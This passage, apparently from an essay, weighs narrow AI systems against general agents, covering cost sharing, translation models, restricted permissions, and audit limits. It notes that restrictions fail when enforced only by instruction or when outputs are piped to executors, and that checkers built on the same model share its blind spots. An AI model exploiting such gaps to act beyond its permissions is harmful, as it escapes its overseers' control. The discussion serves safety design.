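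Businesses that buy AI systems may be more willing than developers to choose narrow ones. A shop that has to pay for its assistant's mistaken refunds gains nothing if the assistant can also rewrite its website. If enough buyers insist on limits, developers will supply limited systems, even if they continue to build general models.

### General models with narrow permissions

People who favour general agents reply to the argument for narrow systems that general models tend to overtake specialised ones, that one system is cheaper to develop than hundreds, and that someone can join narrow systems together, so keeping systems narrow doesn't prevent generality for long.

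Translation supports the first reply, since general models have beaten dedicated systems there. The "No Free Lunch" theorem doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all possible problems, while real tasks often have a lot in common. Drexler describes an early Google network that learned 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a network for one pair, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair systems. Much larger multilingual networks later beat those earlier single-pair systems. So at a fixed size, concentrating on one task helped a little, but size and shared knowledge helped more.

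Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training a model on many tasks can also make it worse at each, when the tasks compete for the same parameters. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as evidence for specialisation, and they may be right about how the models work. But this kind of specialisation doesn't make a model safer, because the whole model can still do everything its parts can.

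The second reply also has some force. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialist costs $100 million, of which $80 million is spent on language and common knowledge that every specialist needs. A hundred separate specialists would cost $10 billion, while one shared base with a hundred adaptations would cost $80 million + 100 × $20 million = $2.08 billion. Sharing a base saves money whenever the shared part is large. Drexler mentions high development cost as a criticism of his own model.

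Neither reply shows that the result must be a general agent. A company can use the cheaper, better, generally trained model and allow it only a few actions. Waymo's Gemini-trained model can't steer, and the refund assistant can choose among only four decisions. Drexler's translation service accepts text and returns text, regardless of what its model has learned about chemistry or history. This response preserves most of the narrow position but leaves it with two weaknesses.

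Narrowness is a property of the whole system, not of the model. If somebody connects the translation service's output to a program that runs whatever text it receives, the service can take actions, although the model hasn't changed. A restriction also protects only as well as it is enforced. Telling a model to stay within certain systems is weaker than giving it no connection to any others, and the break-ins of 2026 happened where developers wrongly believed the model had no such connection.

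Second, a hundred services built on one model share its flaws. Drexler argues that separate systems are safer partly because they can check each other's work. If the system that proposes a payment and the system that checks it are adaptations of the same model, a fraudulent invoice that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Using a different developer's model for the check would restore some independence but lose some of the saving.

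The third reply, that people will join narrow systems together, is the hardest to answer because it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the shop lets its refund assistant email customers, then change orders, then contact suppliers, until it has ten permitted actions instead of four. Each addition saves somebody work, but together they raise the number of possible five-step sequences from 4^5 = 1,024 to 10^5 = 100,000. Auditors who could once check every kind of decision can't check every sequence. Waymo has little reason to add unrelated actions like these, because emailing suppliers wouldn't help a car drive passengers across Phoenix.
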